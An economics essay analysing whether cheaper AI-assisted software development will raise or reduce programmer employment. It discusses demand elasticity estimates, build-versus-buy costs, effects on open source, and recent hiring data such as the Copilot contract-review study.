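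Total spending is a more reliable measure because errors in the software price index don't affect it. US businesses spent 4.9 times as many dollars on software in 2025 as in 2003, or about 2.9 times as many after adjusting for general inflation. The number of developers grew by almost the same factor as this adjusted spending, though part of the match is automatic because the value of in-house software is calculated from programmers' pay. Software spending has therefore paid for a growing profession, and it has grown far faster than the economy. It is uncertain how much spending would have grown if software had stayed expensive.

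### Looking for direct estimates

A better way to measure elasticity is to find a price change that wasn't caused by a change in demand and see how much more people buy. This is difficult for software as a whole. A discount on a single mobile app mainly shows how many people switch from similar apps, and many apps are already free. Business software is often sold under multi-year contracts at privately negotiated prices. A company can't quickly replace its payroll system, so its response to a price change in the first few months is a poor guide to its response over ten years.

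Simple growth figures can be misleading, as computing services show. Fleming reports that spending on cloud computing grew by 38.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2021, and by 38.0 percent after adjusting for price changes. Those figures imply that the price rose by about half a percent a year, so the official price can't explain any of the growth. A new kind of service was spreading, and firms were switching to it from their own computers.

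The most careful recent work concerns demand for the tokens that AI companies charge for. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. It is the source of the often-repeated claim that the short-run elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one. Mert Demirer also co-wrote the GitHub study of code and releases.

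Quality is the main obstacle to such an estimate, because better models cost more and attract more users, which makes buyers look insensitive to price. The researchers avoided this by studying open-source models, since several companies can host the same one and charge different prices for it. When one host changes its price, the model stays the same.

The data consisted of 32,539 daily observations, each of one model at one host. A simple comparison across all models gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, 1.11, also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's popularity on a given day. With its margin of error, that estimate ranges from about 0.7 to 1.5, so it is still unclear whether demand is elastic.

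The estimate also measures competition between hosts more than demand for AI. A developer who finds the same model cheaper elsewhere can switch without using any more tokens. OpenRouter's software often switches automatically, because it favors cheaper hosts when users haven't specified one. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller, and they read their result as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They say the response could be larger over several years, since firms need time to find uses for AI.

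Some estimates are much higher. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, a venture capitalist's blog post (Tunguz 2026), puts the elasticity at 4.3 among customers of the payments company Ramp and at 6.8 on OpenRouter. Tunguz calculates the first number from an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43 percent fall in price, attributing all of the growth to the lower price. But AI models improved greatly over the period, and many companies were using them for the first time. The result also depends on which price is used. The post reports that spending rose 4.7-fold, which would imply a price fall of 58 percent and an elasticity of 2.8.

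The same method fails with data from 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant that year, because customers kept moving to better models, while use grew rapidly. Dividing that growth by a price change near zero would give a nearly infinite elasticity. Meanwhile, the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Economists who study software must also choose whether to measure the price of what people buy or the price of a fixed level of quality.

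Spending has not always risen as tokens got cheaper, either. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the average price businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to 68 cents. The top 1 percent of spenders, who account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by almost 10 percent in August. One month is weak evidence, but if the elasticity of demand were 4.3, a price drop that large should have multiplied spending several times.

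### Why demand for tokens is not demand for software

Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity of demand for tokens would not tell us how AI will affect programmer employment. Many tokens go to uses other than software, such as translation, marketing and role-play. The number of tokens used to produce each piece of software also changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that tokens per request nearly tripled among coding agents, but this doesn't mean that each request produced three times as much software.

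More fundamentally, tokens are an input to software, as coal was an input to iron. When tokens get cheaper, a software firm buys more of them both because it sells more software and because it uses AI in place of people. The labor demand formula from the earlier section on arithmetic separates these effects. If AI makes up a share *s* of the cost of software, the elasticity of demand for tokens is *s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *σ*, where *e* is the elasticity of demand for software and *σ* measures how easily AI replaces the other inputs.

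Suppose AI is 5 percent of the cost and *σ* is 1.1. The elasticity of demand for tokens is then 1.07 if the elasticity for software is 0.5, and 1.15 if it is 2. A software elasticity of 0.5 would mean job losses for programmers and an elasticity of 2 could mean many new jobs, but no existing study is precise enough to tell 1.07 from 1.15. A high elasticity for tokens could even be a bad sign for programmers, because it may mean that firms are quickly replacing them with AI.

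### A range of roughly 0.5 to 2

The official figures are consistent with any elasticity up to about 2.2, or up to between 1.3 and 1.6 after allowing for economic growth or faster price declines. Even an elasticity of zero would fit if the whole 7.1-fold increase in output came from a demand shift. That is unlikely, since many businesses still do work by hand that they would automate if the software were cheap enough, but no study measures how much of this software they would buy at a given price. A reasonable range is 0.5 to 2, with the lower end based on judgment and the upper end on price and output data from the past two decades.

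In the simplest case, a 30 percent gain in productivity would cut programmer employment by 12 percent at the bottom of this range and raise it by 30 percent at the top. Because programming is only part of what buyers pay for, the elasticity needed to keep employment from falling is probably above one, so values in the middle of the range are probably worse for programmers than the simplest case suggests.

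Bessen's prediction can still come true if demand is inelastic. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, the demand shift from 2003 to 2025 would have been large enough to nearly triple the number of developers. An economist who attributes that growth to lower prices will expect AI to add jobs almost automatically. But if the growth came mostly from smartphones, the internet and a richer economy, programmers' prospects depend on whether demand gets a similar boost while AI makes each of them more productive.

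## Where new demand for software could come from, and what could limit it

Data on past prices and output are consistent with an elasticity of demand anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 2. Another approach is to look for the extra software people would buy if it were cheaper. Many programmers believe this extra demand is unlimited. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, quotes the writer Mike Grouchy, who calls demand for software "closer to infinite than fixed".

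Nobody could disprove that, since people can always think of more software they would like, but whether a price cut would add to demand is testable. It would do so only if someone has a use for software that is worth less than today's price but more than the new one, and only if price is what stops them from buying. Phone apps and hospital record systems differ greatly on both points.

### The optimists' case

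In *Jevons paradox*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) suggests that cheaper code could greatly increase demand for custom software. Employers might then want more engineers, because each one would deliver enough value to justify the salary. He compares this to video, where YouTube and TikTok led to many new kinds of content without eliminating professional film crews. He believes there has been "way more demand than supply for custom software" almost since computers were invented.

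In May 2026 Willison still called this his hope, after reading a similar prediction from GitLab, which sells tools to programmers. He also advised skepticism about GitLab's view. The company's share price had halved in a year, and it has a strong incentive to believe that software engineering will grow because its business depends on that growth.

Kent Beck, known for the programming method Extreme Programming, is more cautious. Economists fear deflation partly because buyers may delay purchases when they expect prices to fall further. *Programming Deflation* argues that cheaper code may speed up innovation instead, because the lower prices come from higher productivity. But Beck sees forces pushing the number of programmers both up and down, and he expects value to shift from writing code to understanding systems and exercising judgment.

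The optimists' most concrete evidence comes from small jobs that have become worth doing. Osmani's *The Efficiency Paradox* describes an internal tool that a company keeps postponing because it would take two weeks to build, and that now takes three hours. Findley's *Jevons' Paradox Comes for Software* (2026) reports that upgrading a web application took about 10 hours with an AI agent instead of 100.

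If an hour of this work costs $100, the price of the upgrade falls from $10,000 to $1,000. Every owner of an old application who values the upgrade at between $1,000 and $10,000 becomes a new customer. But each existing customer now needs 90 fewer hours of work, so a consultancy needs nine new customers for each old one to keep its staff equally busy. Findley's experience makes it plausible that new customers exist, but we can't infer from one upgrade whether there are nine for each old one.

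### What lower prices would release

Many consumer apps are free, so price rarely stops people from using them. Cheaper development mainly lets developers build apps for smaller audiences, and the recent surge in new apps has not increased total use. Companies might still hire more developers to compete for the same hours of users' time, but advertising and subscription revenue would limit how many they could afford.

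Cheaper development lowers the number of customers that a packaged business program needs to cover its costs. Suppose 300 dental laboratories would each pay $1,000 a year for five years, or $1.5 million in total, for a program designed around their work. If the program costs $2 million to build and support, nobody will make it, but at $1 million somebody might. Nobody has counted how many such niches there are.

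The evidence of unmet need is strongest for custom systems. Rutt, in *Jevons' Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, imagines a manufacturer with 50 employees that runs its shop floor on spreadsheets and plans production on a whiteboard. If custom software cost a tenth of today's price, the company could afford a program that reads data from its machines, tracks scrap and catches quality problems before a customer does.

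Governments have similar gaps on a much larger scale. According to the UK government's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, 47 percent of central government services and 45 percent of National Health Service services lacked a digital pathway. People moving home had to contact ten organizations. Computer Weekly reported that the government was also spending a smaller share of its running costs on technology than organizations of similar size.

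Price may not be the main obstacle to new government software. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 government-wide digital strategies in 25 years. Digital professionals made up 4 percent of civil servants, compared with an industry average of 8 to 12 percent, and 37 percent of campaigns to recruit them failed. If a staff shortage is limiting how much software government builds, AI could let existing staff build more, which would protect their jobs without necessarily adding new ones.

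The usual evidence of unmet demand for internal tools is the backlog of projects waiting for an IT department. In a pandemic-era survey of 1,002 business and IT decision-makers, the Economist Intelligence Unit found that the average company's backlog went back between three months and a year, according to CIO Dive. Appian, which sells tools for building applications, commissioned the survey.

A backlog can keep programmers busy only for a while. Suppose a team has a year of work waiting, and new requests arrive as fast as it can complete them. If AI raises the team's output by 30 percent, it clears the backlog in a little over three years. If AI doubles its output, it clears the backlog in one year. After that, new requests have to arrive faster to keep the team fully busy. Backlogs are also a poor measure of demand. They leave out tools that employees don't request because they expect IT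 to refuse. They also include some requests that aren't worth even a much lower price, because employees don't pay to make requests.

The last possible source of new demand is better quality and security in software people already use. The UK's main database of criminal records dates from 1974, and the National Audit Office found all front-line police forces still using it in 2023. Replacing old code or fixing security holes takes little of users' time, so this demand could grow even if people had all the applications they wanted. But buyers can't easily see such improvements and may not pay for them until something breaks. Routine upgrades like Findley's are also well specified, so they may be among the first tasks AI can do with very little human help.

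### Attention, upkeep and slow organizations

Newport, who writes about technology and work, hopes that cheaper software will raise demand for programmers, but warns about side effects. Email and Slack made messages so easy to send that people sent far more of them, and the average knowledge worker is now interrupted once every two minutes. New software can use up attention too. If every department builds its own tools, employees have more screens to check and more forms to fill in, so each additional tool is worth less to them. Lower prices would not overcome this form of satiation.

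Someone also has to maintain the additional software. Suppose an internal tool costs $50,000 to write and $10,000 a year to maintain, and the company uses it for five years, for a total of $100,000. If AI cuts the cost of writing it by 90 percent but maintenance costs the same, the total falls only to $55,000. A tool worth $30,000 to the company still isn't worth building, even though writing it would cost only $5,000.

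AI may even raise maintenance costs. Malo and colleagues cite a study in which an AI tool sped up development at first but left the code more complex. Checking that software works also adds to its cost. Beck had recommended in *Trust Factory* that teams slow down to do this, and writes in an October 2026 post that "teams accumulate code faster than they accumulate trust". Maintenance and checking limit growth in demand by making software more expensive, but they also limit job losses because they employ people.

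Rutt calls organizations' capacity to absorb change the weakest link in the optimistic argument. The manufacturer may have nobody who can specify a program, manage the project or deal with failures. Even if code is cheap, a hospital still faces regulations, reluctant staff and old systems that don't work together. In the backlog survey, six in ten leaders had canceled a digital project because they couldn't get the data they needed.

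Some of the projects that organizations complete are not worth much. Tempo Software, which sells planning tools, surveyed 667 planning and project leaders in 2026. Respondents estimated that nearly one in three projects fails to deliver a meaningful return (Williams, 2026, *Tempo study finds one in three enterprise projects fail*).

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between individual and company-wide benefits. Of 1,719 people surveyed in mid-2026, 80 percent thought AI had made them more productive at work, but only 37 percent said it had added to their organization's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

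Rutt expects lower costs to loosen these limits. The manufacturer could hire a part-time technical person or use AI to help specify and manage the program. Rutt leans toward thinking that programming jobs will grow, but says his view is tentative.

If demand for software responds slowly, programmers can lose jobs even if demand is elastic in the long run. Suppose AI doubles programmers' output within three years, while demand for software grows steadily and takes ten years to double. After three years, demand has risen by 23 percent and employment has fallen by 38 percent. Employment returns to its starting level only in the tenth year, and only if productivity stops rising after the third.

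Schmidt, who coaches technology executives, is more pessimistic than Rutt or Newport. He accepts that cheaper code leads to more software, but thinks companies lack good ideas rather than programmers. He also knows a freelancer who now handles six projects at once. He expects the largest increase in software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who make it themselves with AI, without hiring a developer.

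### When building is cheaper than buying

Malo and colleagues study this possibility for organizations and professional buyers. They compare building and buying for one task at a time. A company that uses an expensive image editor only to crop pictures doesn't have to reproduce the whole editor, just the cropping. With constant monthly costs over *T* months, their condition for building is

*B* + *V* + *M* + *T*(*h* + *m*) + *λF* + *Δ* < *Tp* + *I* + *A* + *S*

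The left side includes the costs of writing the tool (*B*), verifying it (*V*), switching to it (*M*), hosting it (*h*) and maintaining it (*m*), and the expected cost of failures (*λF*). The right side includes the monthly price of the product (*p*) and the costs of integration (*I*), administration (*A*, which does not mean productivity here) and being locked in to the seller (*S*). *Δ* covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust, and can favor either choice.

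The paper gives no numbers, so this example is invented. A company with 50 employees pays $20 a month per person for a screen recorder and is planning for the next three years.

| Cost over three years | Buy | Build without AI | Build with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $36,000 | – | – |
| Integration, administration, lock-in | $6,000 | – | – |
| Writing the tool | – | $60,000 | $6,000 |
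| Verifying it | – | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Moving over | – | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Hosting | – | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Maintenance | – | $32,400 | $14,400 |
| Failures (10% chance of losing $40,000) | – | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Lost convenience and trust | – | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | $42,000 | $115,000 | $41,000 |

With AI, building is barely cheaper. If AI had reduced only the cost of writing the tool, building would have cost $61,000, and even with free coding it would have cost $55,000. Building is therefore cheaper only because AI also reduces the cost of maintenance and verification.

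The seller could keep this customer by cutting its price by 3 percent. Customers' ability to build their own software can therefore increase pass-through by pushing prices down before any customer leaves.

### More builders, but few lost sales so far

Malo and colleagues found that customers' ability to build their own software is growing quickly. Since 2023, the length of the software tasks that leading AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days. The researchers also searched for open-source alternatives to 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly. They found 575 candidates, a third of them created after February 2025. A stricter search found only 45, and they treat 575 as an upper limit.

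Their most dramatic example is the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications modeled on products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. In 12 days of public development, people working with AI agents expanded it to 2.6 million lines of code. But the project's own roadmaps listed the typical application as only 50 percent ready for real work.

Spending data do not show customers turning away from commercial software. Packaged software grew from 46.3 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while the share that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The decline in the in-house share is weak evidence, because the national accounts would not capture most of any increase in what in-house programmers produce.

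Installation counts show a similar pattern. Among users of Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs, yearly installations of Notion rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026. AppFlowy, an open-source alternative, had only 2.4 percent as many. The main exception is Bruno, an alternative to the programming tool Postman. Bruno reached 54 percent of Postman's installations, but Postman's own installations more than doubled over the same period. Bruno is also older than ChatGPT. Installation counts also don't show whether anyone canceled a subscription.

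The McKinsey survey provides the best evidence that some buyers are changing their behavior. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents worked for an organization that had skipped at least one software purchase because its staff could build what they needed with AI coding agents. The share was 41 percent in technology and 17 percent in the public and social sector, where the British evidence suggests large unmet needs.

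This doesn't contradict the spending data. A company counted if it skipped even one purchase, and the researchers asked only people whose organizations regularly use AI. If 32 percent of companies skipped one in every 50 purchases, total purchases would fall by about 0.6 percent, which would be too small to notice in national figures. The survey also didn't measure how much money was involved or whether the homemade tools worked.

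Other surveys give different rates because they sampled different groups. Malo and colleagues report that in a 2026 survey of programmers by the website Stack Overflow, 18.6 percent of those who built software in-house said they were replacing paid products. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their team. Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* reports that 35 percent of respondents had replaced at least one subscription product, but Retool sells tools for building internal software and surveyed its own customers and other builders.

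Malo and colleagues suggest checking the Stack Overflow figure again in 2028 and looking for pressure on software sellers' prices and revenue by 2031. They write that the strong form of their warning is wrong if AI keeps improving but few customers replace paid products. They regard the idea that paid applications will almost entirely disappear by 2036 as an extreme hypothesis, not a forecast.

### More software without more programmers

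The usual calculation of how demand affects jobs assumes that programmers make all the software. Suppose AI doubles each programmer's output and the amount of software people use triples. If programmers make all of it, their employment rises by half. If customers make half of it themselves, programmers produce only 1.5 times as much as before, and a quarter of them lose their jobs. In this example, programmer employment falls if customers make more than a third of all software.

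In *Jevons Inversion*, the data blogger David Jayatillake expects millions of people to build their own software with AI agents, while companies need fewer of the developers who build similar applications at one firm after another. Anyone who is good with Excel, he writes, can describe a tool to an agent, test it and ask for changes. A tool for one person on one laptop doesn't need documentation or the capacity to serve thousands of users. Specialists would still work on databases, security and other complex systems, but he thinks there would be fewer of them than there are software engineers today.

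Customers who build their own tools could still create some work for programmers. Organizations with technical support are the most likely to build their own, according to Malo and colleagues, so some jobs may move from software companies to their customers. Customers also duplicate each other's work. If 1,000 companies each spend 50 hours building a screen recorder, they spend 50,000 hours in total, which is more than a software company's team of 20 full-time developers would work in a year. But employees who aren't programmers may do much of this work. Only 36 percent of respondents in Retool's survey identified as software engineers or developers.

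Some tasks don't need a dedicated application. A person who once paid for a program to rephrase text or merge documents can now ask a general AI assistant to do it. Malo and colleagues found no new open-source candidates to replace QuillBot, a paraphrasing tool, and note that general assistants may already cover some of its uses. Jayatillake describes asking an agent for a program to transform some data, running it once and forgetting about it. The job took seven minutes instead of two hours by hand, and nobody had to buy a software product or hire a programmer.

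AI assistants could therefore meet many small needs before those needs become demand for software. Freelance marketplaces, where small businesses hire people for many kinds of work, may offer an early sign of this. In the latest quarter that Malo and colleagues examined, Fiverr had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue was 15.5 percent lower. Fiverr's managers partly blamed AI. But the decline is weak evidence about demand for custom programming, because much of the work on the site is unrelated to software and the average buyer spent more.

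People will probably keep paying for applications that hold shared data, connect to other systems or are backed by a company that takes legal responsibility. An AI assistant can rewrite a paragraph without these features, but a payroll department needs records that several people can check and a system that works the same way every month.

### AI and the supply of free components

Most software builds on open-source components, so their supply affects how cheap new software can become. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, by Miklós Koren and three co-authors, models how AI could both help and harm open source. In the model, a developer invests in writing a package, learns how good it is, then decides whether to share it. Sharing takes effort because someone has to document and maintain the package. Maintainers earn money or recognition when users read their documentation, report problems or hire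 them.

AI agents make packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of writing the next program. But an agent can also choose and install a package without the user visiting the maintainer's website. If agents handle 70 percent of use and only direct users bring maintainers any reward, the reward per user falls by 70 percent. Agents also cut development costs by about 12 percent, but that saving would offset only an 11 percent fall in the reward.

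The paper's formulas and preferred values give the following results when agents handle 70 percent of use. In the first column, only developers rely on agents, and other users still deal directly with maintainers.

| Change from the time before AI | Only developers use agents | Other users do too |
|---|---|---|
| New projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared | none | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
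| Cost of developing a new program | −14% | +16% |

In the second column, AI eventually makes new software more expensive because the supply of free components shrinks so much. But this result leaves out most of the labor that AI saves, since AI in the model only makes existing packages easier to use and doesn't help programmers with the rest of their work. If it also made their own work 30 percent more productive, the same formulas would put the cost of a new program about 5 percent below its starting level.

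Tailwind, a popular toolkit for designing web pages, fits the pessimistic version. Its creator reported in early 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen almost 80 percent, even though more people were using it than ever. But we can't conclude from one project that open source as a whole is losing support. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new public code repositories was 67 percent higher than in the previous 12 months. That is closer to the first column, in which developers start more projects but the number of packages they share doesn't rise.

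Maintainers could also earn money in other ways. Koren and his co-authors propose that AI companies pay them according to how often agents use their packages, much as streaming services pay musicians. For as many new projects to start as before AI, users who rely on agents would have to bring in at least 84 percent as much money as direct users do. If those who rely on agents brought in nothing, at least 84 percent of maintainers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on usage, such as grants and contracts with large companies.

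## What programmer employment has done since 2022

If AI were already creating or destroying a lot of work for programmers, the effect should show up in employment and hiring. Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the number of software developers in the United States has grown, but more slowly than before, and firms have hired far fewer beginners.

### More developers, fewer programmers

Using the household survey, Bessen counts a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than in late 2022. The number of full-time computer programmers fell by 70,000, to 352,000, between 2022 and 2025, so reclassifying programmers as developers could explain less than a fifth of the growth in developers.

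Job postings fell much more sharply than employment. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) reports that postings for software developers on the job site Indeed dropped by more than half during 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had recently edged up. Postings may have begun to recover since. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites a July 2026 Indeed analysis that found developer postings had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year.

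ADP Research, part of the largest US payroll company, reported that the country employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, but the household survey shows rapid growth for most of that period. The household survey is probably the better guide to the national total, because ADP handles pay for only about one in six US workers and its clients aren't a representative sample of employers.

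### The Federal Reserve study

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, examined whether the slowdown was specific to people who program. They used a government database that rates how important programming is in each occupation, and classed the highest-rated occupations as "coders". Besides developers and programmers, the group includes web developers, database administrators and some scientists. Coders numbered about 5.8 million in November 2022 and held 3.7 percent of all jobs. Their number grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1 percent a year afterward.

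Part of this slowdown affected whole industries. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, total employment grew by 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic but shrank by 1 percent a year after ChatGPT's release. To isolate the part specific to coders, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if their number had grown as fast as the number of other workers in the same industries. Compared with this benchmark, growth in coder employment slowed by about 3 percentage points a year, which adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coder jobs over three years.

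Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Many would-be coders found other work, some of it in occupations that may now involve more coding. The cause is also uncertain. The gap widened markedly only in mid-2024, which fits the spread of better AI, but a statistical test for changes in the trend found one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A change in US tax law that took effect in 2022 also required firms to spread the deduction for research and development, which usually includes developers' salaries, over several years. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

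Narayanan and Kapoor think programmer employment is healthier than the method shows. They argue that it misses self-employment and that some programmers may have started businesses instead of taking jobs. They cite evidence that AI makes it easier to start a business, but they don't estimate how many programmers have done so.

### A natural experiment at 5,414 firms

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can be badly misleading. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, published in November 2026 by Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft Research, shows that the firms that later adopted GitHub Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021. A simple comparison with other firms, before and after ChatGPT's release, suggests that adoption cut technical hiring by 10 percent but raised the number of technical workers by 7 percent. Both results partly reflect the earlier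 hiring boom. The same problem may affect the SIEPR brief's finding that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI.

Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates of firms' GitHub contract reviews, which led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to their growth. All 5,414 firms were already using GitHub to manage their code when the business version of Copilot went on sale in January 2023. Each had a scheduled contract review, when its lawyers, security staff and buyers would meet anyway, so adding a new product was easier then. These dates were fixed before Copilot's launch, so firms with early and late reviews should otherwise have grown similarly. The firms employ 45 million people worldwide, including 38 percent of the US programming workforce. The employment data come mostly from LinkedIn profiles and run from January 2021 to June 2025.

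A year after its review, a firm was about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review. It also hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. The review led only some firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect on hiring at those firms must have been larger. In quarterly data, dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption gives a 29 percent fall in technical hiring, from about 55 people a quarter to 39 at an average firm.

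The 29 percent figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 61 percent to a rise of 9 percent. The 7.6 percent decline is more certain, though its margin of error only just excludes zero.

Firms did not detectably lose more technical workers through layoffs or resignations, and their total number of technical workers did not detectably change. A year is too short for slower hiring to affect the total much. The average firm has 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so a 7.6 percent fall in hiring reduces its technical staff by only about 2 percent over a year. The estimate for the total was a fall of 1.6 percent, with a wide margin of error. When scaled up in the same way as the hiring figure, the range runs from a fall of more than a fifth to a rise of about a tenth at the firms that adopted because of their review.

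Several checks support the view that Copilot caused the drop in hiring. Job postings for technical workers fell by about 14 percent, but vacancies took no longer to fill, so firms apparently wanted fewer people and weren't just struggling to find them. Contract reviews before Copilot's launch did not affect hiring, which makes yearly budget cycles an unlikely explanation. Reviews after the launch did not affect accountant hiring, so a general hiring freeze is unlikely too.

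The losses fell mainly on junior engineers in jobs with a lot of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by about 40 percent, while hiring did not detectably change for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers, who write less code. Adopting Copilot reduced the share of junior technical recruits who went into the more code-intensive roles from 72 percent to 52 percent. Firms also became more selective about experienced engineers. Those they hired had, on average, 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree and were more likely to have a graduate degree. There was no sign that firms moved hiring to India, but the estimates for India are too imprecise to rule it out.

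Copilot explains at most about half of the wider slump in technical hiring. Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 percent, which happens to match the estimated effect of adoption. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10, 19 or 51 percent of that decline to Copilot, depending on how far their results apply to firms that would have adopted it anyway.

### Young workers in payroll records

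*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers a much wider range of jobs, using ADP's payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

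The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, and almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed one. According to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers' summary of the new version, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10 percent in the others. As at the Copilot firms, employers adjusted mainly by hiring less. Base pay hardly responded. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

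Software developers fit this pattern. In an earlier version of the study, from November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the results monthly in its *Canaries Dashboard*, which in July 2026 showed large declines for this age group, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

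Critics offer two main alternative explanations, higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after that date but before ChatGPT's release. Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied also began falling that month.

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, points out that AI-exposed jobs are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The employment gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. According to the paper, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position, relative to other young workers, by November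 2022, so the later decline was more than a post-pandemic correction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede part of the point about timing. After they controlled for changes in each firm's overall employment, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier losses. In the August version, estimates of this kind are more sensitive to the choice of method than before. They also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI caused.

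Some of these defenses are weaker for programmers. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so programmers don't account for all of it. But that doesn't explain why young programmers lost jobs, and one possible reason is that technology companies had hired especially heavily during the pandemic. Raymond and Dillon's study is better evidence about the cause, because high interest rates and past overhiring should have affected firms with early and late contract reviews alike.

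Evidence from other countries covers AI-exposed jobs in general, not programmers separately. SIEPR reports that a British study found a similar decline in hiring of young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that researchers found the same difference between age groups in Denmark, but no link between a firm's employment changes and whether it encouraged staff to use AI. The same review describes a study that attributes the falling share of juniors among new hires to remote work. SIEPR suggests that beginners learn more slowly when they work away from experienced colleagues, which makes them less worthwhile to hire.

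### How the total can grow while junior hiring falls

Suppose an industry has 1,000 programmers. Each year 80 leave and firms hire 120, including 50 juniors, so employment grows by 40. If junior hiring then falls by 40 percent, firms hire 30 juniors instead of 50 and employment grows by 20. Total employment can therefore keep growing while first jobs become much harder for graduates to find.

A modest fall in the number of workers firms need can therefore cause a large fall in hiring. At an average firm in the Copilot study, a 29 percent cut in hiring for a year means about 62 fewer recruits, equal to 7.5 percent of the technical staff. If each worker became 8 percent more productive and the firm wanted no additional software, it would need about that many fewer people. Its hiring could recover once its staff had shrunk to the new level.

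Employment by age is also hard to interpret because a cut in entry-level hiring takes years to reach older age groups. Suppose firms hire 50 programmers aged 22 each year and all of them stay, so there are 200 aged 22 to 25. If firms start hiring only 30 a year, this group shrinks to 160 after two years and 120 after four. But 50 people still turn 26 each year until the first smaller group reaches that age, so the number of older programmers would hold up for four years even if AI had not made them more valuable. The modest declines among slightly older developers could be an early sign of this effect. Raymond and Dillon's evidence for experienced engineers avoids the problem because it counts new hires in each group.

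There are also reasons to expect AI to affect beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that AI is good at applying written knowledge, which is mostly what graduates bring to a job, but worse at replacing what people learn through practice. Raymond and Dillon add that junior engineers often work on small, well-defined pieces of code, while experienced engineers combine coding with design and coordination. In experiments, beginners often gain the most speed from AI, but firms don't necessarily want more of them, because an experienced engineer with the same tool may be able to do their tasks too.

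Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect because firms have adjusted mainly through hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in March 2025 New York began asking companies whether AI was a reason for their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, but even accurate answers would leave out the people firms never hired.

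### Why the figures do not reveal the elasticity

Recent employment growth, like Bessen's output figures, combines the response to cheaper software with other changes in demand. The annual average number of US developers grew by about 6 percent between 2022 and 2025. Suppose AI raised output per developer by 15 percent over that period and, for simplicity, that labor is the only cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI alone would have cut developer employment by 7 percent, so other growth in demand must have added about 14 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, AI alone would have raised employment by 7 percent, so other changes in demand must have reduced it by about 1 percent.

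Both are plausible because the economy was growing, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom were holding technology companies back. The observed 6 percent therefore fits either inelastic demand in a fairly good market or elastic demand in a poor one.

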